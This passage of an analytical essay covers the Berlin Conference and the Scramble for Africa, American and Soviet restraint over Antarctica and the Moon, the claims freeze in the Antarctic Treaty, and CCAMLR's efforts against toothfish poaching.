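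The prospect of the conference also encouraged governments to claim land, because those that already held some would have a stronger position in the talks. Craven lists several examples. Germany declared protectorates over Togoland on 5 July 1884 and Cameroon on 14 July. Britain sent a consul to make treaties in the Niger delta. While the delegates met in Berlin, the German adventurer Carl Peters was collecting treaties in East Africa, hoping his government would grant him a charter. In December the British ambassador in Berlin warned London of "the Scramble for territory which is likely to immediately succeed the Conference".

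The free-trade zone was the most promising part of the Act, since it could have made claims in the Congo basin pointless. If a claimant had to govern a coast at its own expense while merchants of every nation traded there duty-free, its benefit from claiming first in the earlier two-state example might fall from 9 to 4, while the benefit to the state that waited might rise from 1 to 6. Each state would then do better by waiting, whether the other waited (5 against 4) or claimed (6 against 3), so there would be no race.

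That result depends on the claimant keeping the market open. If it expects to close the market once it is in control, it expects the 9 again. The Berlin powers left the Free State to apply the rules that limited its own income. They agreed on no inspections or penalties, and the commission that might have monitored the river was never formed. After the state created a monopoly, Britain eventually compiled a 265-page brief accusing Leopold of violating the spirit of the Act. Leopold still kept the Congo for seventeen years after he declared the land and its rubber his state's property.

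### How much did Berlin matter?

Historians mostly reject the popular belief, shared by Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, that European statesmen divided Africa at the Berlin conference. Partition was not on the agenda, and many borders already existed. Sybil Crowe, who published a history of the conference in 1942, thought its legal importance had been grossly exaggerated. She pointed out that monopolies followed despite the Act's promise of free trade, and that its rules on occupation covered coasts, nearly all of which had already been claimed. Thomas Pakenham reversed the popular account and wrote that the Scramble had precipitated Berlin.

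International lawyers tend to give the conference more weight. Antony Anghie argues that it turned Africa into a conceptual terra nullius, because the delegates discussed how to acquire it without asking whether anyone had the right to. Van der Linden cites Makau wa Mutua's view that the powers were seeking legal protection for wrongs they had already committed. Some Africans held a similar view at the time. A week before the signing, the *Lagos Observer* wrote that the world had perhaps "never witnessed a robbery on so large a scale" (African Arguments, *A robbery on so large a scale*, 2024).

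These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Crowe asked whether states obeyed the rules and Anghie asks what the rules assumed. One difficulty for Anghie's reading is that European states acquired most of their African territory through treaties with local rulers, as van der Linden shows, and a treaty of cession makes sense only if the ruler has something to cede. Judge Hardy Dillard made the same point about protectorates in the Western Sahara case: "You do not protect a terra nullius." European governments treated African rulers as sovereign when they wanted them to sign treaties and often ignored them afterwards.

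Accounts also differ on whether the occupation rule mattered later, away from the coasts. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*, a textbook chapter, says it helped settle some boundary disputes between colonies. Swanepoel follows the historian Simon Katzenellenbogen, who found that it never decided a colonial boundary in Africa and that governments invoked it mainly for show.

The conference had its clearest effect on the Congo. The recognitions and border agreements made around it gave Leopold a state in central Africa; otherwise he would have had only a set of doubtful contracts and a flag. For the rest of Africa, the historians' view seems closer to the truth, since the race for territory had begun earlier and would very likely have continued without any conference.

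### What drove the Scramble

The low cost of conquest is part of any explanation of the scramble. Steamboats, quinine and better guns, which Headrick emphasises, let small European forces enter and hold the interior. Leopold, for example, kept the Congo venture going for most of the 1880s on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 dollars a year, which a rich man could afford. But low cost does not explain the timing very well, because steamers with crews taking quinine had gone up the Niger in the 1850s, a generation before the scramble.

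Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher attributed the scramble to strategic rivalry. They argued that after Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, France sought compensation in West Africa. The timing seems to support them, since the French government ratified a treaty that the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza had made on the Congo five months after the British bombarded Alexandria. But P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins objected that French forces had begun moving inland from Senegal in 1879. The occupation of Egypt may have made the rivalry worse, but it did not start French expansion. European politics explains Bismarck's conduct better than France's, since he had reasons to isolate Britain and to keep France busy far from Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871.

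Others emphasise the role of individual Europeans in Africa. The Stanford historian Steven Press traces hundreds of deeds from 1882 to 1885 in which European businessmen and firms claimed to have bought political rights from African leaders, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Rogue Empires*, a summary of his book. The buyers usually did not care whether the leaders understood the documents. Brazza lacked full authority to make his treaty, and Peters was working for a private society. These men often chose which places Europe claimed, but they needed a government's backing to uphold a claim. In quieter times a government might well have ignored them, and their role does not explain why so many governments in the 1880s chose not to.

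There is little evidence from the Congo for J. A. Hobson and Lenin's view that investors with surplus capital pushed their governments into the Scramble. Leopold's allies in Manchester did lobby the Foreign Office, and 36 merchants and manufacturers signed one petition. But they were asking for access to a market and had few investments there to protect. The historian Roger Anstey concluded that such pressure was not essential to Britain's decision to recognise the Association.

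Fear of exclusion explains more of the Congo case than anything else. Britain wanted to trade there but did not want territory, and it worried that France would shut its merchants out once the French had ratified Brazza's treaty. So it offered to recognise Portugal's old claim to the river mouth in return for a 10 percent limit on tariffs. That alarmed the French and the Germans, as well as British merchants who distrusted Portuguese officials. While the Anglo-Portuguese treaty awaited ratification, France took its option on the Association's land to guard against Britain and Portugal. The treaty had collapsed by mid-June, but the option remained and pushed Britain and Germany towards Leopold. Each government could describe its actions as a precaution. The historian John MacKenzie has described the whole Scramble similarly, as a response more to what governments feared might happen than to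 what had happened.

Fear also explains why countries with a strong free-trade tradition ended up with colonies. Many British politicians and economists regarded colonies as a waste of public money. An open Africa would have suited them better than a divided one, but only if the other powers kept it open too, and nobody at the Berlin Conference could guarantee that.

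## Why leading powers declined to claim Antarctica and the Moon

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, as the European powers in Africa had been, and by early 1958 they ran the two largest programmes in Antarctica. Yet neither claimed any of it, and in the 1960s they also agreed not to claim the Moon.

A state shows restraint when it is able to claim a territory and decides not to. It is able if it can reach the place and do there whatever the law requires for title. If it cannot, the lack of a claim is not evidence of its intentions. Restraint also differs from delay, in which a state means to claim but is waiting for a better moment. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart because they see no claim in either case, so the evidence has to come from internal papers or from what the state does later.

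### How the United States put off a claim

In 1924 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, declared that discovering unknown land and formally taking possession of it "does not support a valid claim of sovereignty" unless settlement follows. Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, traces later policy to this statement. The United States recognised no claims to Antarctica, made none itself and reserved all its rights. Hughes's rule suited a continent that nobody could settle, but the government did not apply it everywhere. In the Palmas arbitration, which it lost four years later, it relied mainly on discovery. In Antarctica it has kept to the rule for a century, according to *One century of US policy toward Antarctica*.

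Meanwhile, Americans were building up the basis for a very large claim. Richard Byrd, a naval officer, led a series of expeditions from 1928 and flew over the South Pole in 1929. In 1946–47 the navy sent 13 ships and 4,700 servicemen on Operation Highjump, which discovered more of the continent than all earlier expeditions combined. By the late 1950s the United States had a basis for claiming 80 percent of Antarctica, according to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention* (1989), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. That area overlapped all seven existing national claims. But a basis for a claim is less than a title, and by Hughes's own test most of the flights and maps did nothing to establish one.

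At first the United States was only putting off a claim to Antarctica. In 1948 it offered to make one and merge it with the seven existing claims under a joint government, but the claimants did not agree. In July 1954 planners for the National Security Council, the president's main forum on defence and foreign policy, recommended announcing a claim soon. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that was premature. But using declassified papers, Dobransky points out in *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* that nobody on the council opposed making a claim eventually.

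The council looked at the question again in September 1955, when it learned that a Soviet expedition was on its way. Its planners said the United States could keep reserving its rights, claim only the sector between 90° and 150° west, which no state had claimed, or claim that sector and every other area where Americans had been active. They thought either claim would counter the Soviets better than reserving rights would. Eisenhower was unconvinced. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he asked in January 1956 what the country would get in return for the expense, and said that before he bought a horse he wanted to know what he would do with it "besides feed him".

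By May 1957 the State Department had drafted a policy that treated the question as "not whether to assert a claim but when". Boggs (1957) sent the draft to the planners in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*. The draft proposed 1 January 1959, the day after the end of the International Geophysical Year, a research programme for which a dozen countries had set up Antarctic stations. If the Soviet Union claimed first, the United States was to announce its own claims immediately. The National Security Council agreed in June to wait until the research year was over.

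The plan was abandoned before the end of winter. By February 1958 the Soviets had five bases, all in the sector Australia claimed, and were building a sixth. When the National Security Council (1958) met on 6 March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to claim as much as possible and keep the Soviets out of any joint administration. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he had agreed at first but now thought that a wide claim would immediately bring conflicting claims, and that only force could remove the Soviets. Eisenhower raised the point about force with Admiral Arleigh Burke, who spoke for the Chiefs. Burke replied only that he doubted bases there were practicable.

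The council chose a joint arrangement that would include the Soviet Union, and in May Eisenhower invited eleven governments to negotiate one. The treaty they signed in 1959 froze existing claims and ruled out new ones. From then on the American position counts as restraint, but only cautious restraint, because the United States still reserved its rights. No state has claimed the sector between 90° and 150° west.

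### Soviet reasons for not claiming

The Soviet Union was at first unable to claim part of Antarctica. It had hunted whales in Antarctic waters since 1946 but had no stations on the continent until its expeditions of the mid-1950s. It did have a legal argument. In notes to other governments in 1939 and 1950, it refused to recognise any claim and asserted a right to take part in any settlement because the Russian navigator Bellingshausen had supposedly discovered the continent in 1820. According to *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, his records mention no sighting of land identified as part of the continent.

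Once the Soviets had bases, they could have claimed the land around them. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) judged this unlikely because a claim would start a dispute with Australia and set limits on where the Soviets could operate, whereas a state that claimed nothing could work anywhere. The estimate is an outsider's view of Soviet thinking, but it fits what the Soviet government did.

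### The Moon and Article II

The National Security Council also discussed space at the same meeting in March 1958. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, listed curiosity, military considerations, prestige and scientific observation as the four motives for exploring it, and did not include acquiring territory.

In September 1960 Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that states apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space and celestial bodies (Guido, *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*). In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously resolved that all states were free to explore and use celestial bodies but that none could appropriate them. In December 1963 it passed another resolution, which specified the forbidden means of appropriation. Neither resolution was a treaty, but in June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted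 a draft treaty. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, but the United States accepted the wider scope of the Soviet draft, which covered all of outer space.

The drafters knew of the Antarctic example. In 1962 the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee described the Antarctic Treaty as an "excellent precedent", according to *Does Space Law Prevent Patterns of Antarctic Imperialism in Outer Space?* (Padden, 2022). The Soviet delegation also remarked on the similarity between American attitudes to sovereignty in the two places. The remark was partly critical, since in Antarctica the United States had rejected other states' claims while keeping the right to make its own. The US Defense Department had resisted letting Antarctica become a precedent for space. In March 1958 Burke had warned more broadly that the Soviets might propose the same scheme for other parts of the world.

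Article II of the Outer Space Treaty repeats the 1963 wording almost unchanged. It makes outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "not subject to national appropriation". The words "by claim of sovereignty" rule out the kind of declaration that won Clipperton for France. "By means of use or occupation" rules out effective occupation, so a lunar base gives the state that runs it no title to the ground, however long the base remains. "By any other means" covers any other basis for a claim, such as discovery.

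The Antarctic Treaty left seven existing claims in place, while Article II of the Outer Space Treaty allows no claims to the Moon. A complete ban was easier to agree on for the Moon because no government had a lunar claim to give up. Guido misses this difference by treating the two rules as the same ban on claims.

Renouncing territory on the Moon also meant giving up little at the time. A Soviet probe had carried national emblems there in 1959, which might have supported a weak claim, but neither country could yet land anyone. The United States could not have begun to occupy lunar territory until July 1969, when the Apollo 11 astronauts planted an American flag, and by then the treaty forbade it to claim any. That November, Congress passed a NASA budget law requiring crews on missions funded entirely by the government to plant the American flag and no other. Congress added that the flag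 was a symbol of national pride and not a claim of sovereignty. The disclaimer had some legal purpose, since a flag can be evidence of the intention to act as sovereign, which the Greenland judges had required for title.

### Four explanations

Historians and officials have offered several explanations for why the two powers made no claims. It is hard to tell which explanations are right while circumstances stay the same, because all of them predict no claim. But each implies that a different change would lead the state to make one.

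| Why the state does not claim | When it would claim after all |
|---|---|
| The territory is not worth its cost | When someone finds a resource there that is cheap enough to extract |
| Access to the whole is worth more than ownership of a part | When other states begin to shut it out |
| A claim would provoke a rival's claim | When no rival is able to respond |
| A claim would harm its reputation | When the governments it wants to impress stop objecting |

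Eisenhower's remark about the horse supports the first explanation. So does the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), which records that in June 1957 the defence secretary complained about the expense and Dulles wanted to spend no more on Antarctic science than necessary. However, announcing a claim costs almost nothing, and the United States was already paying for its stations. The draft of May 1957 described Antarctica as having little or no present economic value but still recommended a claim, in case new technology changed that. Low value therefore explains the lack of hurry better than it explains the final decision. In the Truman Proclamation of 1945, the United States claimed the resources of its own continental shelf, where oil made a claim worthwhile. But no rival had a competing claim to that seabed, so the case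 fits the third explanation equally well.

To illustrate the case for access, suppose a continent has six equal sectors, and a state gains 10 units a year from working in an open sector and 25 from owning one. A power that can work in all six gets 60 if the continent stays open, but only 25 if it takes one sector and the other owners shut it out of theirs. A state that can reach only the nearest sector gets 10 from openness and 25 from ownership. Powers with long reach should therefore prefer an open continent, and local states should prefer to own their part. This fits the two superpowers, which made no claims, and Argentina and Chile, which did. It doesn't fit Britain, which had the world's largest navy when it made the first Antarctic claim in 1908.

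The documents support this explanation well. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs objected to claiming only the unclaimed sector because others might take it as tacit approval of claims to the rest of the continent. In January 1958 Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge of the negotiations, told the Joint Chiefs that an international regime would guarantee access to all of Antarctica, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). The CIA expected the Soviets to judge any regime largely by whether it left them free to go where they liked. But no one was keeping either power out, so both had access before any treaty protected it. Australia had hastily invited the Soviet expedition, which ignored the invitation.

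Fear of a rival's claim appears often in the American papers. In the two-state example used earlier, claiming first benefits a state only if its rival keeps waiting. If the rival responds at once, both end up worse off than if neither had claimed. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, warned in April 1957 that an American claim could encourage a Soviet one. But the CIA thought the Soviets would probably make no specific claim even if the United States did, and the council had that estimate among its papers when Dulles predicted conflicting claims. Dulles may have been thinking partly of friendly governments. Burke shared the fear of a Soviet claim but wanted the United States to claim first.

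The years before the Soviet expedition are a better test of whether the prospect of a Soviet response was the main obstacle to an American claim. From Highjump until late 1955, the United States had no serious rival on the continent, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand later indicated that they would welcome an American claim to the unclaimed sector. The United States still made no claim, so the main obstacle in those years must have been something else, most likely the low value of the land. The Soviet presence probably had more influence on the decision of 1958.

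Concern for reputation most clearly affected the timing of a claim. Dobransky describes State Department officials warning in January 1958 that a claim during the research year would damage the United States' image. The CIA expected the Soviets to denounce any American claim as imperialism and to find support in Asia and Africa, particularly from India, which had tried to raise Antarctica at the United Nations in 1956. Yet the 1957 plan was to make the claim the day after the research year ended, so officials had evidently thought the embarrassment would be bearable if they waited. Public statements are weaker evidence of motive. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, spoke of keeping the continent from becoming "an object of political conflict", but he was unlikely to say publicly that it was too expensive to own, even if that was a reason.

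Access seems the most convincing explanation for the Moon, although the access that mattered was mostly to orbit. Eisenhower wanted other governments to accept that intelligence satellites could pass freely over their territory, and according to Terrill, a colonel who wrote a history of early space law, he cared more about that than about being first into space. A state that wants its satellites to fly over other countries has a strong reason to oppose sovereignty in space. That reason applies less directly to the lunar surface, because a claim there would not have blocked any satellite's path around the Earth. The low value of the land and the bad publicity a claim would have brought were probably enough to discourage one. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a use for lunar territory, so we can't tell from the 1960s what either would have done if it had.

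## How the Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims

Seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica and would not give them up. The United States and the Soviet Union did not recognise these claims, but they avoided adding to the dispute by making none of their own. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the claims without requiring either side to change its position.

### Seven claims

The dates and grounds below come from *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*.

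| Claimant | Year | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 1908 | Discovery |
| **New Zealand** | 1923 | A sector facing its own coast |
| **France** | 1924 | Discovery |
| **Australia** | 1933 | A sector facing its own coast |
| **Norway** | 1939 | Early use of the area by its whalers |
| **Chile** | 1940 | A sector facing its own coast |
| **Argentina** | 1943 | A sector facing its own coast, and a weather station on Laurie Island since 1904 |

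Britain's claim included all of Argentina's and all but the westernmost ten degrees of Chile's, according to *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* (Hayton, 1960). The overlap included the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. The Peninsula's name was also in dispute, and the Argentines called it San Martín Land, according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* (1959). Australia, Britain, France, New Zealand and Norway recognised one another's claims. Argentina and Chile did not recognise each other's, though in 1941 they jointly declared that nobody else had sovereignty over the Peninsula.

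None of the seven claimants had a strong legal title. *At the Brink of Doomsday*, a legal study of disputed and shared territories, finds that no claimant had tried to govern its sector continuously before claiming it. The claimants later cited Huber's remark in the Palmas case that the signs of sovereignty vary with time and place, and argued that a survey or a research station might be enough to establish sovereignty on the ice. But *New Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961* (Gaston 1996), which draws on foreign ministry files, finds that New Zealand's government avoided drawing attention to its claim because the title was so doubtful.

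When title to territory is doubtful, each rival claimant has a reason to keep building there, since one more hut might decide the dispute in its favor.

### Two plans from 1948

In August 1948, the United States proposed a joint government for Antarctica. Britain accepted the plan in principle and New Zealand was willing to discuss it, according to *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic*, which reprints the British statement of January 1949. Most of the other countries were unwilling. Norway rejected the plan in November, according to *Rejection by Norway* (The Press, 1948).

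Chile had refused in October. Its foreign minister told the American ambassador that no Chilean government could abandon the claim without seriously clashing with public opinion. In its note, Chile also cited Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, as a failed example of joint control. States had agreed in 1872 to leave those islands open to everyone and owned by no one, but after prospectors found coal there, no authority existed to settle companies' disputes over land, and Norway eventually obtained sovereignty.

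*The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State* (Bowers, 1948) relayed a Chilean counterproposal to Washington. The interested states would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions would not strengthen anyone's future claims. The arrangement would last at least five years while governments looked for a final solution. The plan, which came from the Chilean Julio Escudero Guzmán, contains the main idea of the later treaty.

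The State Department came to accept the idea, and by January 1950 it had a revised draft ready to give to the Chileans (Hulley, 1950, *Memorandum by the Officer in Charge of British Commonwealth*). But the governments did not adopt the draft, and for most of the 1950s nothing prevented a new base from strengthening a claim.

In January 1949 Britain, Argentina and Chile announced that they saw no need to send warships south of 60°S that season, apart from customary routine movements. The announcement did not restrict bases. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, fired over the heads of a British party trying to set up a station. The next year an Argentine expedition put up a hut close to a new British base on Deception Island. Britain sent a frigate with fifteen marines and two policemen, who dismantled the hut and arrested the two men in it, and crowds protested in Buenos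 Aires.

In May 1955 Britain also applied on its own to the International Court of Justice to settle the dispute. Argentina and Chile refused to accept the court's jurisdiction, so the court dropped the case without ruling on how much occupation the law required for a claim in Antarctica.

### What the International Geophysical Year changed

During the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month scientific programme that began in July 1957, twelve countries set up about fifty stations in Antarctica. They agreed informally that nothing they did there during the programme would affect anyone's claim. The United States built a station at the South Pole, where six of the claims met, and the Soviet Union built one near the point farthest from any coast. The programme was in effect a successful trial of Escudero's idea.

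Hayton points out that the informal agreement lapsed at the end of 1958, and that anything a state did in Antarctica from then until a treaty came into force counted fully towards a claim. This made the problem of competing claims more urgent, because states could now use stations they had built for science as evidence of title.

Historians disagree about how much the treaty owed to science. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica* gives much of the credit to scientists and diplomats who wanted to continue the research. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, considers the Cold War more important. He quotes Henry Dater, an American official who wrote in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". He also cites John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years. Heap thought "fear of chaos" over the claims was a principal motive,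 and that the parties gained little from the treaty but each stood to lose something without it. His account better explains why states with little interest in research signed. But governments had had this fear since at least 1948 without reaching an agreement, and the research year gave them a formula they had already tried.

### From the first talks to ratification

After Eisenhower's invitation in May 1958, diplomats from the twelve countries began meeting privately in Washington that June. By mid-May 1959, they had met 46 times.

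The American conditions for signing included a freeze on rights and claims, peaceful use and an effective right of inspection. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* also ruled out signing unless the seven claimants and the Soviet Union all signed. This was sensible, because a freeze gives an advantage to any claimant that stays outside it and keeps building.

The Soviet Union at first objected to the draft article on claims. Over lunch at the Soviet embassy on 11 May 1959, the ambassador and Paul Daniels, the American negotiator, agreed that the objection had been largely a misunderstanding, since neither country recognised any claim. After two more meetings, Daniels concluded that the only remaining disagreements were over who could join later and how to settle disputes, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11,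 1959* (1959).

The formal conference opened on 15 October 1959. Gaston identifies nuclear explosions and the admission of new members as its most disruptive issues. Australia and Argentina proposed to allow non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that the Soviet Union wanted a complete ban, and the final treaty contains one. The delegates let any United Nations member join the treaty but gave a vote only to states active in Antarctic research. Disputes can go to the International Court of Justice only if every party consents, because the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries rejected compulsory rulings.

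The twelve states signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. Britain ratified first, in May 1960, and Argentina, Australia and Chile ratified last. The treaty entered into force only once all twelve had ratified, on 23 June 1961, so no claimant had to stop strengthening its claim while a rival could still strengthen its own.

The treaty's timing was lucky. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited the United States in September 1959, and five months after the signing the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which badly damaged relations. *At the Brink of Doomsday* argues that luck and goodwill matter less than they seem to, because the UN Charter already obliged states to pursue a peaceful settlement. That duty may help explain why nobody tried to settle the matter by war, but it does not explain the freeze, because the same duty had existed since 1945, through a decade of failed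 proposals.

### Article IV

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) froze territorial claims in two paragraphs. The first protects what each state already had, and the second makes later activity irrelevant to legal title to territory.

| Provision | Who benefits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **1(a)** | The seven claimants | Signing does not renounce a claim already made |
| **1(b)** | States with a basis of claim, such as the United States and the Soviet Union | Signing does not give up or reduce that basis |
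| **1(c)** | States that recognise no claims, and claimants that do recognise one another | Signing does not affect a state's position on anyone else's claim |
| **2, first sentence** | Every party | Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim |
| **2, second sentence** | Every party | No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force |

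Article IV(1)(b) of the Antarctic Treaty protects the activities on which a country could base a territorial claim. These include American flights and surveys before the treaty, as well as the earlier expeditions and stations of countries that had already made claims.

The French tried to remove 1(c) on the second day of the conference. Phleger (1959), in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, records that the Americans told them it was essential. Without it, a claimant could later have argued that by signing a treaty that protected claims, a state had accepted them as valid. International courts do sometimes treat silence as acceptance, as Singapore's island case shows.

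Before the treaty, a new British base in the part of the Peninsula that Argentina and Chile also claim would have helped Britain's case, and Argentina would have had to protest or build a base of its own. Under Article IV, if Britain built a base there today, both countries' titles would remain as good or as bad as they were in June 1961, whether or not Argentina objected. Britain would also lose no title if it closed every base it has.

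The freeze weakens the incentive to race. In the earlier example of a coast worth 100, rivals spent up to the whole 100 on opening posts early. Once a post earns no title, a government should pay for it only if the research, or another benefit of being there, is worth the cost.

The base might still be useful if the treaty collapsed. On a plain reading, an arbitrator would even then have to ignore it as evidence of title, because Britain built it while the treaty was in force. But governments that had abandoned the treaty might not go to an arbitrator, and one with a runway and a winter crew would be in a stronger position than one with an archive of old maps.

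### How the other rules support the freeze

Article I forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. If a claimant could station troops in a disputed area, its rivals would have to worry about losing it despite Article IV. States may still use soldiers and military equipment for research or other peaceful purposes, which matters because several countries depended on their armed forces to supply their stations.

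Inspection lets states check that others are complying. Under Article VII, any party with a vote can appoint observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect every station, as well as ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. States must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance. The US Navy expected real searches. Owen reported in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica* that the coding equipment on ships likely to be inspected was limited to items that foreigners could see without serious harm.

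Inspection and the freeze depend on each other. Before the treaty, if a government let foreigners search its base without permission, a rival could have cited this as evidence that the government did not own the territory. Article IV removes that risk. Article VIII also makes observers and exchanged scientists answerable only to their own country. If Argentina could prosecute an American inspector in the sector it claims, it would be exercising sovereignty there, and the United States would feel bound to object.

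The states with a vote are called consultative parties. The twelve original signatories have this status permanently, while a later member has it only as long as it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station or sending an expedition. A state that builds a station can therefore gain influence over the whole continent, but not title to any part of it.

Consultative parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This protects the seven parties with territorial claims, because by 1989 there were 22 consultative parties, and the fifteen without claims could have outvoted them under majority rule. Changing the treaty itself requires the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties. A slightly different procedure has been available since 1991, but it still requires all of them to ratify the change.

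The drawback is that decisions become harder as membership grows. If each party independently objected to one proposal in twenty, a group of 12 would unanimously approve about 54 percent of proposals and a group of 22 about 32 percent. The actual rates would differ because objections are not independent and governments can bargain before a meeting, but they would still fall with more parties.

### Objections

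The treaty settled nothing about sovereignty, and some critics called it a lost opportunity for that reason. But the alternatives had already failed. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica* concludes that any attempt to decide who was right would probably have produced no agreement and continued rivalry. Countries also gave up little by postponing the question, because nobody was yet making money from the land.

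Postponement is a stronger answer because the treaty has no end date, though many people have thought it was about to end. Beck found that The Times and even Daniels described it as a thirty-year agreement. After thirty years, any consultative party could call a conference to review the treaty, and a party can withdraw if an amendment approved there fails to enter into force within two years. Withdrawal takes another two years. *At the Brink of Doomsday* describes the wider treaty system as running to at least 2048 and warns of a race if it lapses, but that date comes from the later environmental agreement that bans mining, and the freeze on claims does not depend on it.

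Others objected that twelve governments had no right to run a continent. The Economist approvingly called them a "peace club" in 1961, though "club" also fits the complaint that they excluded other countries. Poland had a team working in Antarctica and asked to attend the 1959 conference, but did not get a seat. Many African and other developing countries later preferred to make Antarctica a world park and part of the common heritage of mankind. *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, replied that members without a vote could attend meetings and that the parties kept the UN informed.

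That reply does not answer the complaint about votes. Poorer states cannot easily earn them because Antarctic research is expensive. Growth in membership is a better answer. Poland gained a vote in 1977 and India in 1983, and the treaty now has 58 parties. Wide membership also matters because a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined. Under Article X, members need only make appropriate efforts to keep anyone from acting against the treaty's purposes.

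States still act as though presence strengthens their claims, and this is the hardest objection to answer. They keep bases in the sectors they claim, print maps with their own boundaries and use their own place names. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Antarctic territorial claims* states that nothing done under the treaty improves or weakens a claim, yet Australia has not given up its own. Some of this activity is for voters at home and does rivals no harm. But *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica* warned in 1989 that claimants would not accept the compromise for long if they thought they could secure full title without giving up too much.

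States without claims have caused much of the recent concern. In February 2024 China opened Qinling, its fifth Antarctic station, in the sector New Zealand claims. Under Article IV the station does not affect New Zealand's title or give China any. In May 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard concerns that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea were a search for oil. Russia describes its work there as scientific. Inspectors can see what equipment a ship carries, but the same survey can serve geological research or oil exploration, so inspection may not establish its purpose.

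At their May 2024 meeting in India, the consultative parties failed to agree on giving Canada or Belarus a vote, though neither country was asking for territory. Decisions require consensus, which reassures countries with territorial claims but also lets any voting member hold up an applicant for reasons that have little to do with Antarctica.

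## How Antarctic fishing rules cope with toothfish poaching and krill demand

The Antarctic Treaty left ownership of the land unsettled, but the sea around it is more valuable. The sea contains toothfish, often sold in shops as Chilean sea bass, and krill, the shrimp-like animals that whales, penguins and seals eat. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has to limit the catch of both.

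### The 1980 convention

On 20 May 1980, states meeting in Canberra adopted the convention that created the commission. The convention entered into force in 1982. Like the Antarctic Treaty, it leaves Antarctic claims frozen, but it covers more sea. Its northern boundary runs between 45°S and 60°S, so it includes the waters around islands such as France's Kerguelen and Australia's Heard Island.

Article II of CCAMLR's *The Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources* makes conservation the objective and specifies that this "includes rational use". Fishing must leave each harvested population large enough to replace itself, preserve the relationships between that population and the animals that depend on it, and avoid changes that the ecosystem could not recover from within two or three decades. Most fishing agreements of the time dealt only with the species being caught.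 Because so many animals eat krill, CCAMLR's scientists aim to set krill limits that leave about 75 percent of the unfished stock in the sea, compared with 50 percent for toothfish.

Members disagree about what "rational use" permits. *'Rational use' in Antarctic waters* (Jacquet, Blood-Patterson and colleagues, 2016) found that some members had interpreted it as an unrestricted right to fish. *Conservation at CCAMLR*, by the United States and Australian delegations to CCAMLR, argues that conservation is the only objective and any use must be consistent with it. The wording of the treaty article supports the second reading better, since it treats use as part of conservation and then restricts that use.

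The commission's 27 members, 26 states and the European Union, meet in Hobart every October. A scientific committee advises on catch limits for each species and area, some as low as 32 tonnes. The commission decides by consensus, so one member can block any new limit.

### Toothfish poaching

Longline ships began fishing for toothfish in the late 1980s. CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme* dates the first signs of poaching to 1993, in the South Atlantic. By 1996, poaching had spread to the southern Indian Ocean. The Australian Antarctic Program, in *A history of the Patagonian toothfish fishery*, estimates that poachers there may at first have taken two to three times the total legal catch.

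In November 1999, after the commission's annual meeting, the New Zealand minister Simon Upton said that poachers had caught more than 90,000 tonnes of toothfish in three years, more than twice the catch in the regulated fisheries. He also said, in a statement on the news site Scoop, that their ships had killed 175,000 to 250,000 seabirds. TRAFFIC, a wildlife trade monitor, used trade records to estimate the illegal catch of Patagonian toothfish in 1999/2000 at 21,500 to 33,800 tonnes, about half of world trade in the species.

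Many poaching ships flew the flags of states that were outside the commission and so not bound by its rules, but some belonged to members. In a release on ScienceBlog, a campaign group names Russia, Uruguay and Korea as members implicated in illegal fishing and complains that the commission did not penalise them.

### Making poached fish harder to sell

The commission has no ships and cannot arrest anyone. It publishes two lists of vessels that have fished illegally, one for members' ships and one for all others. Members are supposed to refuse these vessels licences and port services. Getting off a list can be difficult. In 2025 Iran asked the commission to remove the *Koosha 4*, but members kept it on until someone independent could confirm that the ship was out of service.

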